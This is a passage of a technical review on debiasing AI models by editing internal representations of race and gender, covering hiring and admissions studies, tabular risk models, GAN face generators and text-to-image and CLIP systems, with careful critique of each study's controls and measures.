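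Some of the differences between languages may come from translation. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten models in eight languages and found that a test item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. A feature could therefore seem language-dependent partly because the translated sentence is worded differently. Rewording the sentences within each language would show how much a feature's effect varies with wording alone.

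### Where to edit

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also compared the layers where a stereotype is easiest to detect with those that most influence the answer. To find where it is easiest to detect, they took stories that do contain the answer, added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two versions apart. The probes worked best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama, and at layers 21 to 23 in the other two models, which have 36 and 42 layers.

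To estimate each layer's influence, the researchers compared two versions of a prompt, for example with and without the evidence that settles the question. They used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if that layer's activation were replaced with the one from the other version. Influence was greatest at the final layer in all three models. The distance between the two peaks was 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

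A likely reason for the gap is that the middle layers combine information from the story, question and answer, while later layers turn it into a choice of words. A probe can read information whether or not the later layers use it. But the measures probably account for some of the gap too. The final layer's activation directly determines the next word, so its influence is almost certain to be high. The stereotyped answer in each of the probe's pairs is also wrong, so the probe may partly detect a contradiction with the story.

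The layer where a probe works best is therefore not necessarily the best one to edit. The final layer may not be either, because an edit there may change the model's choice of words without changing the reasoning behind it. In the ablation tests, a feature's layer explained less than 0.2% of the variation in how much bias rose or fell. In Llama, the effect shrank slightly towards the later layers, although estimated influence increased. Someone choosing a layer would need to try the edit at several depths and measure bias each time.

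### Bias neurons in four languages

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect bias in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They used prompts such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in probability between "Women" and "Men". They then zeroed the 500 neurons that contributed most and tested the models on versions of BBQ in all four languages.

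| Model | Bias before | Bias after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama's bias almost disappeared, but its score on the knowledge test also fell by ten points. General damage to the model may explain part of the improvement, since a model that picks one of the two people at random gets a bias score of zero. The bias scores also cover only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased before the edit, and some of those scores would probably fall after any disturbance to the model.

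When Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons separately for each language, any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. Pairs of social categories shared more, between 11.4% and 80.8%. This overlap could be consistent with the SAE results, where no feature's effects held across categories, because a neuron can be among the top 500 for both age and disability and still affect one far more than the other. Such a neuron would fail Tumurchuluun's criterion.

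English and Chinese shared the most neurons, and pairs that included Filipino shared few. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that models represent bias differently in languages with less training text. But the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while those for the other languages covered seven categories, so the low overlap may come from the subject matter.

Methods that change a model's weights have worked better across languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that training a model in English to avoid stereotyped answers made them much less frequent in every language tested. In *Dual Debiasing* (2025), editing a model with prompts in one language also reduced gender stereotypes in others, and German prompts worked best for both German and Czech. Changing the weights can alter many features at once, so these methods don't need a single feature that works in every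 language.

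## Race and gender directions in hiring and admissions decisions

Removing race features from patient notes barely changed a model's decisions, and removing stereotype features worked in some languages but not others. The problem may have been the features, or editing demographic directions may not work well. Directions found with labels help researchers tell these explanations apart, because they know from the start which examples involve which group.

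Two studies from 2025 used race and gender directions to steer models' hiring and college admissions decisions. Both also tried their edits on prompts unlike those used to find the directions, the closest test so far of whether an edit transfers. One edit failed when the researchers rewrote an applicant's profile as a list, but the other, based on invented scenarios, worked on real CVs.

### Applicants who differ only in name

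Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave short profiles of invented applicants to two small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2B (an older model than Gemma 2 2B). The models answered "Yes" or "No" on whether to admit or hire each applicant. Admissions profiles named one of 20 universities and gave the applicant's grade average and number of clubs and strong recommendation letters. Hiring profiles named one of 40 jobs and gave the applicant's experience, degree and referrals. The profiles didn't mention race, but the applicant's first name suggested it. The study used 100 names each for Asian, Black, Latino and White applicants.

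To measure bias, they gave each set of qualifications a name from each group and calculated

BiasScore = 100 × average of σ(D_Asian, D_Black, D_Latino, D_White)

where D is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, σ is the standard deviation, and the average is over profiles. A profile adds 0 if all four applicants get the same answer, 43.3 if one gets a different answer from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, so its answer depended on the name for between 27% and 31% of profiles. It accepted 62% of White applicants and about 50% of Black ones. (The score also rises when a model reacts to particular names for reasons unrelated to race, so a fair model might not score exactly zero.)

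Asking Gemma to be fair didn't work. Telling it not to discriminate raised its BiasScore for admissions to 19.60 and cut acceptances by 25 percentage points. Adding that "we" do not support affirmative action made it reject everyone, which produces a perfect BiasScore of 0, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

### How distributed alignment search works

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the part of Gemma's activations that encodes race. DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), copies part of an activation from one input to another and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should.

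Copying a single neuron's value from one run of a model to another often fails because each neuron mixes several things. Geiger and colleagues show this in a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both true. Its two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds some of both, and copying one neuron's value can give the wrong answer. After the activations are rotated back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and copying it always gives the right answer. DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent.

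One of Nguyen and Tan's examples shows how this works for race. Gemma admits Scott, who has a 3.46 grade average and eight clubs, to Harvard. If Scott's profile carries the name Deandre instead, Gemma says no. The researchers also run Gemma on a different profile, in which Deandre has a 1.61 average and no clubs. They then replace part of Scott's activation with the matching part of Deandre's:

h′ = h_Scott + P(h_Deandre − h_Scott)

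P is the projection onto a candidate subspace, which is a set of directions and all their combinations. Training adjusts the subspace until the edited run gives the same answer as changing the name would, in this case "No". A subspace that copied Deandre's weak grades could also produce a "No" here, but it would give the wrong answer on pairs where a weak applicant's name turns a rejection into an acceptance.

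The method requires pairs of names and the model's answers to both, but not a label for each activation. It also captures any feature of a name that affects the answer. Half the names were male and half female, so the "race subspace" may partly represent gender.

Nguyen and Tan got the best debiasing with a subspace of 500 dimensions, about a quarter of Gemma's 2,048. They tried every layer and several tokens, and editing worked best at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. There, the edited run gave the intended answer up to 85% of the time for admissions (layer 10) and 84% for hiring (layer 12), compared with about 50% for guessing. At the last token of the name, it did so at most 66% of the time, possibly because names of different lengths misalign the tokens.

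### Averaging race away

Nguyen and Tan tried two ways of removing race from the subspace. Race averaging replaces each applicant's position within the subspace with the average over applicants of all races and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Race projection sets the position to zero. As controls, they projected out a random 500-dimensional subspace and averaged the whole activation. The table gives Gemma's BiasScore, with the percentage-point change in acceptance rate in brackets.

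| Edit | Admissions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 |
| Race averaging | 5.75 (+5.0) | 5.31 (+2.3) |
| Race projection | 2.60 (+7.6) | 0.00 (−64.4) |
| Random projection | 0.00 (−55.4) | 0.00 (−64.4) |
| Averaging the whole activation | 11.94 (−0.8) | 29.30 (−23.8) |

Averaging cut the admissions score by more than half, and acceptances fell only slightly. It also slightly reversed the bias, with 63% of Black applicants accepted and 58% of White ones. Projection did even better on admissions, but it made Gemma reject everyone on hiring. Removing a random subspace made Gemma reject everyone on both tasks. Such a small model seems unable to work reliably with a quarter of an activation removed.

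The method worked less well on Llama. Averaging lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised the hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84. The edit cut Llama's hiring rate for Asian applicants from 83% to 20% and raised its rate for White applicants from 50% to 85%.

### From admissions to hiring, and from sentences to lists

Nguyen and Tan then took the subspace that Gemma had learned from admissions profiles written in sentences and used it in three new settings.

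| New setting | No edit | Race averaging | Random projection | Averaging the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

Removing a random subspace did almost as well on the hiring task as the edit being tested, so the result is less of a success than it looks. The two differ by 1.28, about as much as two measurements of the unedited model on the same task (8.55 and 7.28). A fairer control would have averaged within a random subspace instead of removing it, but Nguyen and Tan don't report one.

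When the profile was written as a list, race averaging lowered the score only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. Nguyen and Tan describe the change of format as seemingly innocuous, but the prompts also differ in content. In the version written in sentences, the university accepts 1% of applicants and the model is instructed to be very selective. In the list version, the university accepts 20% and the model is instructed to consider carefully. The subspace may have failed because of the new instructions rather than the layout.

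When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the race subspace worked only about as well as averaging the whole activation. Gemma had favoured White names, but with race stated, it accepted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black ones. Given this reversal, the model may well process names and stated race differently. Hu and colleagues similarly found separate representations for explicit mentions of race and for hints in medical notes.

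Transfer in the reverse direction was better. A subspace learned from lists reduced the score on profiles written as sentences from 10.94 to 6.44 and hardly changed acceptances. But averaging the whole activation reduced it to 7.31, so even this result isn't strong evidence for a shared race subspace.

### Company details bring bias back

Karvonen and Marks used larger models and 111 real CVs from people in information technology. They added names and pronouns to suggest that each candidate was Black or White and male or female, and asked each model whether to interview them. The gap is the difference in interview rates between two groups with otherwise identical CVs.

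Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement on equal opportunity. In a simple version of the test, all the models had small gaps, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added the name of a real company, sometimes the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

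The instructions failed even though two of them explicitly forbid this kind of bias. One rules out "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups", and the longest warns that a language model might favour one group out of good intentions. With the longest instruction and Meta's company description, Mistral Small 24B selected 53% of Black candidates and 40% of White candidates for interview. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about the same size in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

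Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the racial gap only in some conditions. Averaged over the four instructions, GPT-4o's gap with Meta's description was 6.6 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it, and Gemini's fell from 8.4 to almost nothing. But when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to 4.6 points for GPT-4o and 7.4 for Gemini. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models in a Singaporean setting, also found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could increase it.

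Karvonen and Marks found no sign of the bias in the reasoning either, whether they searched it for mentions of race and gender or had GPT-4o review it. This was true even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams but not Todd Baker, whose CV was the same. It raised similar concerns about both, including their mostly military or government experience, but concluded that her skills would transfer and that he might not be in the top tier.

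However, the direction of the bias differs between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on over 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and there was no measurable gap in 2026. A correction that pushes decisions towards one group could therefore make a newer model more biased. Moving every candidate to a neutral midpoint avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which group the model favours.

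### The affine edit step by step

Karvonen and Marks built their edit from an existing set of 116 scenario templates, in which a model decides on things like jobs and loans. A language model had written the templates, and the names, pronouns or descriptions in them signal race and gender. The procedure at each layer has four steps:

1. Run the model on the templates and average its activations over all tokens, separately for each group. For race, call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
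2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry of the result by that entry's standard deviation σ, and rescale to length one. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation to the midpoints for race and gender:

h′ = h − (h·u_race − b_race)u_race − (h·u_gender − b_gender)u_gender

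Step 4 applies to every token in every layer. If the race and gender directions aren't at right angles, each correction slightly shifts the other reading, so the readings end up near the midpoints rather than exactly on them.

Without the division in step 2, u would be an ordinary difference-in-means direction. Dividing gives less weight to entries that vary a lot, which reduced the damage to Gemma 3's general abilities, but the edit no longer makes the two groups' averages equal. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Step 2 then gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.5). Moving both groups to the midpoint along this direction leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), about a third as long as the original. A linear classifier could still use the remaining difference to detect race, so the edit lacks LEACE's guarantee. It can still reduce bias if the model's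 decision depends mostly on the part it removes.

Projection badly damaged the Gemma 3 models but not Gemma 2 27B or Mistral, so the midpoint mattered mainly for Gemma 3. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the damage is related to Gemma 3's unusually large activations.

### Results on real CVs

The table shows the racial gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for Black candidates. In the college test, the CV had no name, and the only sign of race was membership of an alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White.

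| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | After the edit | College only | After the edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 | −2.2 | −3.71 |

After the edit, all the average gaps were below 2.5 points, and most were below 1. The edit worked just as well with General Motors' description and an instruction to be highly selective. It was somewhat less effective for gender. With Meta's description, Mistral's gap in favour of women fell from 6.8 points to 2.4.

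The college result is the best evidence that the direction represents something more general than names. Moving activations to the midpoint of a direction based mostly on names removed most of the gap between Howard and Georgetown graduates. That gap could partly reflect the colleges' prestige or location rather than race, but the direction has no obvious connection to prestige. Deleting names from CVs would not have removed the gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that languages can still reveal ethnicity, and hobbies gender, after CVs are anonymised. Karvonen and Marks's directions cover only Black and White candidates and two genders, so they might not help with the Malay and Indian applicants in that study.

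The edit worked less well with some instructions than it did on average. With the third instruction, it increased Gemma 3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With the fourth, it turned a gap of 0.5 points in favour of women into one of 3.2 points in favour of men. These nearly cancel in the average. In the college test, the edited model favoured graduates of the mostly White colleges by 4.5 points with one instruction. Each rate comes from about 220 candidates, so some of this is probably noise, but the individual results matter because an employer would use one prompt rather than average over four.

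Karvonen and Marks ran the edited models with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt, so their results show what the edit adds to those instructions, not how well it works alone.

### More interviews for everyone

In the simple test, the edit changed the overall share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's description, it raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias does not seem to be the main cause of this rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates, so closing the gap could have produced any rate between the two. After the edit, it accepted 67% of both groups, well above the earlier rate for Black candidates. In the General Motors test, the acceptance rate rose similarly, from about 59% to 74%.

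The edit must therefore have changed something besides race and gender, perhaps how strict the model was. The same model lost 3.71 points on MMLU. Mistral did not have this problem. Before the edit, it accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates. Afterward, it accepted about 33% of each. The edit removed the bias by taking away Black candidates' advantage, as the anti-bias instructions had asked.

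### Why did one edit transfer better?

The size of the change in prompts doesn't explain the difference. Going from short invented scenarios to full CVs with a company description seems a bigger change than going from sentences to a list. But the two studies differ in at least five other ways, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

An important difference between the methods is how freely each could fit its training data. Choosing 500 dimensions out of 2,048 means setting 500 × 1,548 = 774,000 independent numbers, and Nguyen and Tan had 2,000 training examples for admissions. Such a subspace can easily fit accidental features of one prompt. A single direction has far fewer numbers to set, and Karvonen and Marks didn't fit it to the model's decisions at all. Intervening on a large subspace also removes more unrelated information. Those 500 dimensions could have held some of Gemma's information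 about applicants' qualifications, which averaging would have blurred.

Training a subspace on answers can also produce what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose the reading along one direction in an activation is +1 for White applicants and −1 for Black ones, but this direction has no effect on later layers. A second direction affects the answer, but the reading along it is normally the same for everyone. Neither direction is responsible for the model's bias. A third direction lies halfway between them. Copying a White applicant's reading along this third direction into a Black applicant's activation adds one unit of each original direction, so the answer changes as if the applicant's race had changed, and DAS training would favor the third direction for this reason.

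Averaging along the false direction could reduce measured bias. It would move the second direction's reading by half a unit one way for White applicants and half a unit the other way for Black applicants, which could offset a bias from elsewhere in the model. But the two would cancel only if their sizes matched, and a new prompt could easily change that. This is only a possible explanation for Nguyen and Tan's results. They edited the main stream of activations that runs between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

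DAS sometimes transfers well. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and the subspaces represented whether the price was above the lower bound and whether it was below the upper one. They worked almost as well with irrelevant text before the instruction, or with "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Each needed only 5–10% of the activation space. In a model with random weights, the method sometimes found a subspace that gave the intended answer up to 69% of the time, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but the figure fell to zero on new prompts. A good score on the training format is therefore weak evidence that a subspace represents anything, and it makes sense to treat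 Nguyen and Tan's transfer tests as more informative than their 85% figure.

The location of the edit probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan edited one token in one layer. Later layers can still pick up race from the applicant's name and reintroduce it into the decision, much as later layers recovered erased part-of-speech information in Elazar and colleagues' experiment. Karvonen and Marks edited every token in every layer, which leaves fewer ways for race to affect the decision. However, editing more layers isn't enough by itself. Ahsan and Wallace removed race features from five consecutive layers while a model read patient notes, and the removal made almost no difference.

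Varied training prompts should also help transfer. Nguyen and Tan changed the university, name and numbers in one fixed paragraph, and their subspace failed to transfer. Partly for that reason, Karvonen and Marks averaged over 116 scenarios, which would mostly have cancelled out anything peculiar to one scenario. But Wu and colleagues' price experiment also used a single basic prompt, and its subspaces transferred to small changes.

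Model size may matter as well. The models Karvonen and Marks used had 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's had 2 and 3 billion. The smaller models were fragile in general. Ordinary requests for fairness made Gemma reject everyone and Llama accept nearly everyone. A larger model may represent race more consistently, or it may be better at making decisions when an edit disturbs it.

The last difference is in the measures. BiasScore counts every profile where the answer depends on the name, while the gap in interview rates lets opposite changes cancel. If a model accepts ten CVs only with a Black name and ten others only with a White name, the gap is zero even though the name decided all 20 cases. Judged by the gap between White and Black applicants, Nguyen and Tan's transfer to hiring was excellent, because the gap fell from 9.75 points to 0.75. Their attempt with lists would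 still be a failure, since the model rejected almost everyone. The choice of measure therefore explains some of the contrast but not the worst result.

Someone could settle much of this by applying the affine edit to Gemma 2B with Nguyen and Tan's two prompt formats, first using directions from the 116 scenarios and then using directions from the single admissions prompt. If only the first set transferred, varied prompts would be the likely reason. If both did, the size of the subspace or the place of the edit would matter more.

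### What this means for features found without labels

Karvonen and Marks succeeded where prompts failed, so editing a model's representation of race can evidently work. On patient notes, prompts did better than removing SAE features, but the problem may have been the features chosen. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study fits this explanation, because a labelled direction for race had strong effects there, while SAE features showed no apparent connection with race. However, the patient notes involved different models and the bias there was small to begin with, which could also explain the weaker result.

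Karvonen and Marks used SAEs to look for early signs of bias, though they didn't try removing SAE features from hiring decisions. They estimated how much each feature about a quarter of the way through a model affected its choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features among the most influential seemed to become more biased once the prompt included realistic details. If this pattern holds, it could reveal a hidden bias in a model that passes a simple test. But they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that the pattern might be due to chance. The method also gave inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

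### Moving a race vector between prediction tasks

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tested transfer between tasks that have less in common than admissions and hiring. It used TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. One task was to predict urinary tract infections in young children from seven yes-or-no facts. The other was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. Both tables include a column for race.

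The researchers made two kinds of pairs to find a race direction. "Flip" pairs differ only in the race column. For the other kind, a language model also changed any columns it judged race would affect. The steering vector is the difference between the layer 10 activations for the two halves of the pairs. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of this vector to its activations. They measured unfairness as the average change in the predicted probability when race changes. The table shows how steering changed unfairness, with the change in accuracy in brackets.

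| Source of the vector | Tested on infections | Tested on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Infections, flip | −0.154 (−0.055) | −0.089 (−0.043) |
| COMPAS, flip | −0.125 (−0.010) | +0.165 (−0.025) |
| Infections, language model | −0.021 (0) | −0.018 (−0.020) |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 (0) | −0.046 (−0.006) |

Unfairness fell in seven of the eight cases, including all four where the vector came from the other task. Surprisingly, the exception was the flip vector from COMPAS applied to COMPAS itself. It made predictions slightly fairer at low strengths but much less fair at the strength used in the table. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this is because the flip pairs leave other columns unchanged even though those columns are strongly correlated with race.

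Anderson and colleagues conclude that TabPFN may represent race in the same way for both tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Disabling layer 10 reduced unfairness by only 1.6%, so that layer can't contribute much to it alone. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the two halves of a pair equally far apart at that layer, but it can still shrink the difference between their predictions by making both more extreme. For example, log odds of 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 50% and 73%. Adding 3 to both gives 95% and 98%, which looks much fairer although the effect of race on the log odds is unchanged. A random vector of the same length might do this too, and they don't report trying one. The affine edit is less open to this objection because it moves the two groups by different amounts, towards the same point.

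Anderson and colleagues also report that steering reduced mainly the direct effect of race, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several cases. They interpret the indirect effect as bias that reaches the prediction through correlated features. In COMPAS, these could include a defendant's number of earlier offences. However, their formulas define the indirect effect as whatever passes through layer 10, so the figures don't isolate that bias. Still, if policing differs by race, so will the number of recorded offences, and a model that doesn't use the race column can give Black defendants higher risk scores.

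## Demographic features in image models

The race and gender directions in the hiring studies came from labelled examples or from pairs of names. In image generators, researchers found gender directions without labels as early as 2020. Side effects are easy to see in images, because an edit meant to change a face's gender may also visibly change its age, pose or background.

### Gender directions in face generators

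A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real photos. In StyleGAN2, one of the best-known GANs, a small network first converts the random numbers into a list of 512 numbers, called w, that every later layer uses.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used a version of StyleGAN2 trained on portrait photos. They sampled many values of w, the list of numbers from which the model generates an image, and ran PCA on them. To edit a face, they added a multiple of one component to its w. They then looked at the edited faces and named the components by hand.

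The first component mostly changed apparent gender. Finding it didn't require a set of examples chosen to vary in gender, such as Bolukbasi's word pairs, because portraits already vary so much in gender. The second component changed both gender and head rotation. Applying it in only the first three layers mostly just rotated the head.

Other attributes were harder to separate. Pushing a face far towards "male" tended to put a microphone in front of it, while pushing it towards "female" produced a more frontal portrait. Adding makeup had little effect on male faces, and no combination of edits produced a masculine-looking child. Härkönen and colleagues judged these results by eye.

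*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) introduced SeFa, which doesn't require sampling images. A GAN's first layer typically computes y = Az + b from its input z, so moving z by αn changes y by αAn. SeFa finds the unit-length directions n that maximize ‖An‖², which are the top eigenvectors of AᵀA. *OptGAN* (2022) notes that this is roughly PCA on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on its inputs.

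The SeFa paper also measured which attributes changed together, by editing 2,000 generated faces along each direction and recording the change in a classifier's scores. The table compares SeFa with InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that uses labels.

| Direction | Change in gender score | Change in age score | Change in glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeFa, gender | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa, glasses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
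| InterFaceGAN, gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The two SeFa rows are identical because SeFa found no separate direction for glasses. Adding glasses changes too little of the picture to rank highly among SeFa's directions, and older people in the training photos wore them more often. Labels reduced the mixing of features but didn't remove it. The glasses direction that InterFaceGAN found using labels changed the gender score more than the glasses score.

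Some of this entanglement could come from the classifier, which was trained on the same celebrity photos as the generator. If the men in those photos tend to be older, the classifier may associate wrinkles with men, and its gender score would rise whenever a face looked older.

PCA's perpendicular directions are also part of the problem. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. They report cleaner edits, again judged by eye. Their only quantitative measure, how far the edited images as a set differ from the originals, fell from 25.3 to 20.1. But a direction that barely changes the images would also score well on this measure.

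### Suppressing gender in text-to-image prompts

Newer image generators take a written prompt. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder from the CLIP family turns the prompt into activations that guide the picture. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* edits these activations so that prompts about occupations produce a more even mix of men and women. The method, called SAE Debias, has three steps:

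1. Run the text encoder on the Bias in Bios biographies and train an SAE on the activations at the end of each text.
2. For each of the 28 occupations, average the SAE features over the men's biographies and over the women's, and subtract the second average from the first. Call the result Δ.
3. When a prompt names an occupation, change the activation at the job word to h′ = h + γWΔ, where W is the SAE's decoder and γ is a small negative number.

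Step 2 uses labels for both gender and occupation, and the SAE may not be necessary. Because the decoder is linear, WΔ is the difference between the average SAE reconstruction of the men's activations and that of the women's. If the reconstructions are accurate, WΔ is almost the same as an ordinary difference-in-means direction, which the paper doesn't test.

Because Δ always points from women to men and γ is always negative, the edit pushes every occupation towards women, including nursing. This should worsen the imbalance in occupations that the generator already draws as women.

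To test the method, the researchers generated ten pictures for each of 83 occupations with prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse". They asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each person looked male or female. The skew is the percentage of pictures that show an occupation's more common gender, averaged over occupations.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the skew fell from 85.18 to 83.49, or from 707 of the 830 pictures to 693, a difference of 14 pictures. A perfectly fair generator would score about 62 on this test rather than 50, because ten coin flips rarely split evenly. The edit closed only about 7% of the gap between the original score and 62.

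A control experiment also casts doubt on whether the gender direction caused the change. The researchers replaced the difference between the men's and women's features with their average, which should have little to do with gender. The average gave a skew of 81.52 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 81.93 for the gender direction, and 82.77 on version 2.1, compared with 82.53. The gender direction was clearly better only on version 1.4. Disturbing the prompt in almost any direction might therefore have a similar effect.

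Skew fell most on the newer SDXL, by over 6%, but image quality also fell. The Inception Score, which is higher when pictures are varied and a classifier recognises them easily, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. On the three older versions, it dropped by at most 2.4%. Pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before on every version, as measured with CLIP. Explicit requests for a man or a woman still worked, and on version 1.4 the share of pictures with the wrong gender fell from 0.84% to 0.06%.

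At least 55 of the 83 occupations in the test were new to the method. For these, it mixes the known directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new job word. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the new occupations, so we can't tell how well this works. The method also ran on four versions of Stable Diffusion, but calling it "model-agnostic" is generous because each version needed its own SAE and all use CLIP-type text encoders.

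### What counts as balanced?

A result like 83.49 depends on BLIP-2's labels as well as on the generator. Suppose a share q of the pictures show women, and BLIP-2 labels a share a of the women as men and a share b of the men as women. The measured share of women is then

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

If BLIP-2 mistook a fifth of female firefighters for men because of their helmets, but never made the opposite mistake, it would classify an evenly split set of pictures as 40% women. For BLIP-2 to count 50% women, the generator would have to draw women 62.5% of the time. A stereotype in the classifier can therefore hide one in the generator or make a balanced generator look biased.

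BLIP-2 seems reliable on clear cases, since its labels almost always matched prompts for a man or a woman. But a prompt for "a person" may well produce more ambiguous faces, and weakening gender in the prompt should make them more common. BLIP-2 has to label each of these male or female, so a change of 14 labels could mean that the generator produced 14 more people of the less common gender, or that some faces became harder to classify.

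A generated person has no gender beyond how the picture looks, so it's reasonable to measure appearance. The natural standard for that measurement is how people see the pictures, but the paper reports no comparison with human viewers' judgments. It acknowledges that it covers only two genders.

The 50/50 target is also a choice. A company may want equal numbers of men and women in a job advert, while a textbook about the history of nursing may need the actual proportions. The prompt "a nurse" doesn't specify which is right. Balancing the numbers also doesn't control how the people look. A generator could draw as many female chefs as male ones but make all the women young. This is a real risk, since SeFa's gender direction changed age almost as much as gender.

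### Separating gender from content in CLIP

CLIP's text embeddings also determine which photos an image search returns. Many methods remove gender from these embeddings by projecting out a few directions. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can't work well because the same directions carry both bias and content. Its method, Sparse Embedding Modulation, edits SAE features instead.

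To measure the mixing of occupation with gender and race, they wrote prompts that paired 100 occupations equally often with each gender and each of seven racial groups. They trained one probe to predict the occupation, then trained a second to predict the gender or race from the first probe's output scores alone. If occupation and gender were fully separate, the second probe would predict gender no better than chance.

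On the smaller of two CLIP models, the second probe classified gender correctly 92.3% of the time when the first probe used CLIP's own embeddings, and 80.0% when it used SAE features. For race, the second probe's accuracy was 95.7% with embeddings and 75.5% with SAE features, compared with about 14% by chance. SAE features therefore separate the concepts better than the embeddings do, but far from completely.

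The method gives each feature two scores. The content score is the share of 328 neutral prompts on which the feature is weaker than on the search query. The bias score is high if the feature responds strongly and specifically to one group, for instance to "A portrait of a man." The method combines the two scores into a multiplier M for each feature and sets the feature's value to

f′ = Mf + (1 − M)m

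where m is its median value on the neutral prompts. M is below 1 if the feature is tied more closely to gender than to the query, so the edit moves it towards a neutral value, much as an affine edit would. If the two scores are equal, M is 1 and the feature stays as it was. People have to supply the prompts that name the groups, but no labelled photos.

The table compares this version with projection. The first two rows give accuracy at recognising blond hair in celebrity photos for the group on which CLIP is least accurate. The other rows show how far the top 500 search results were from a fair mix for stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal". FairFace and CelebA are collections of face photos.

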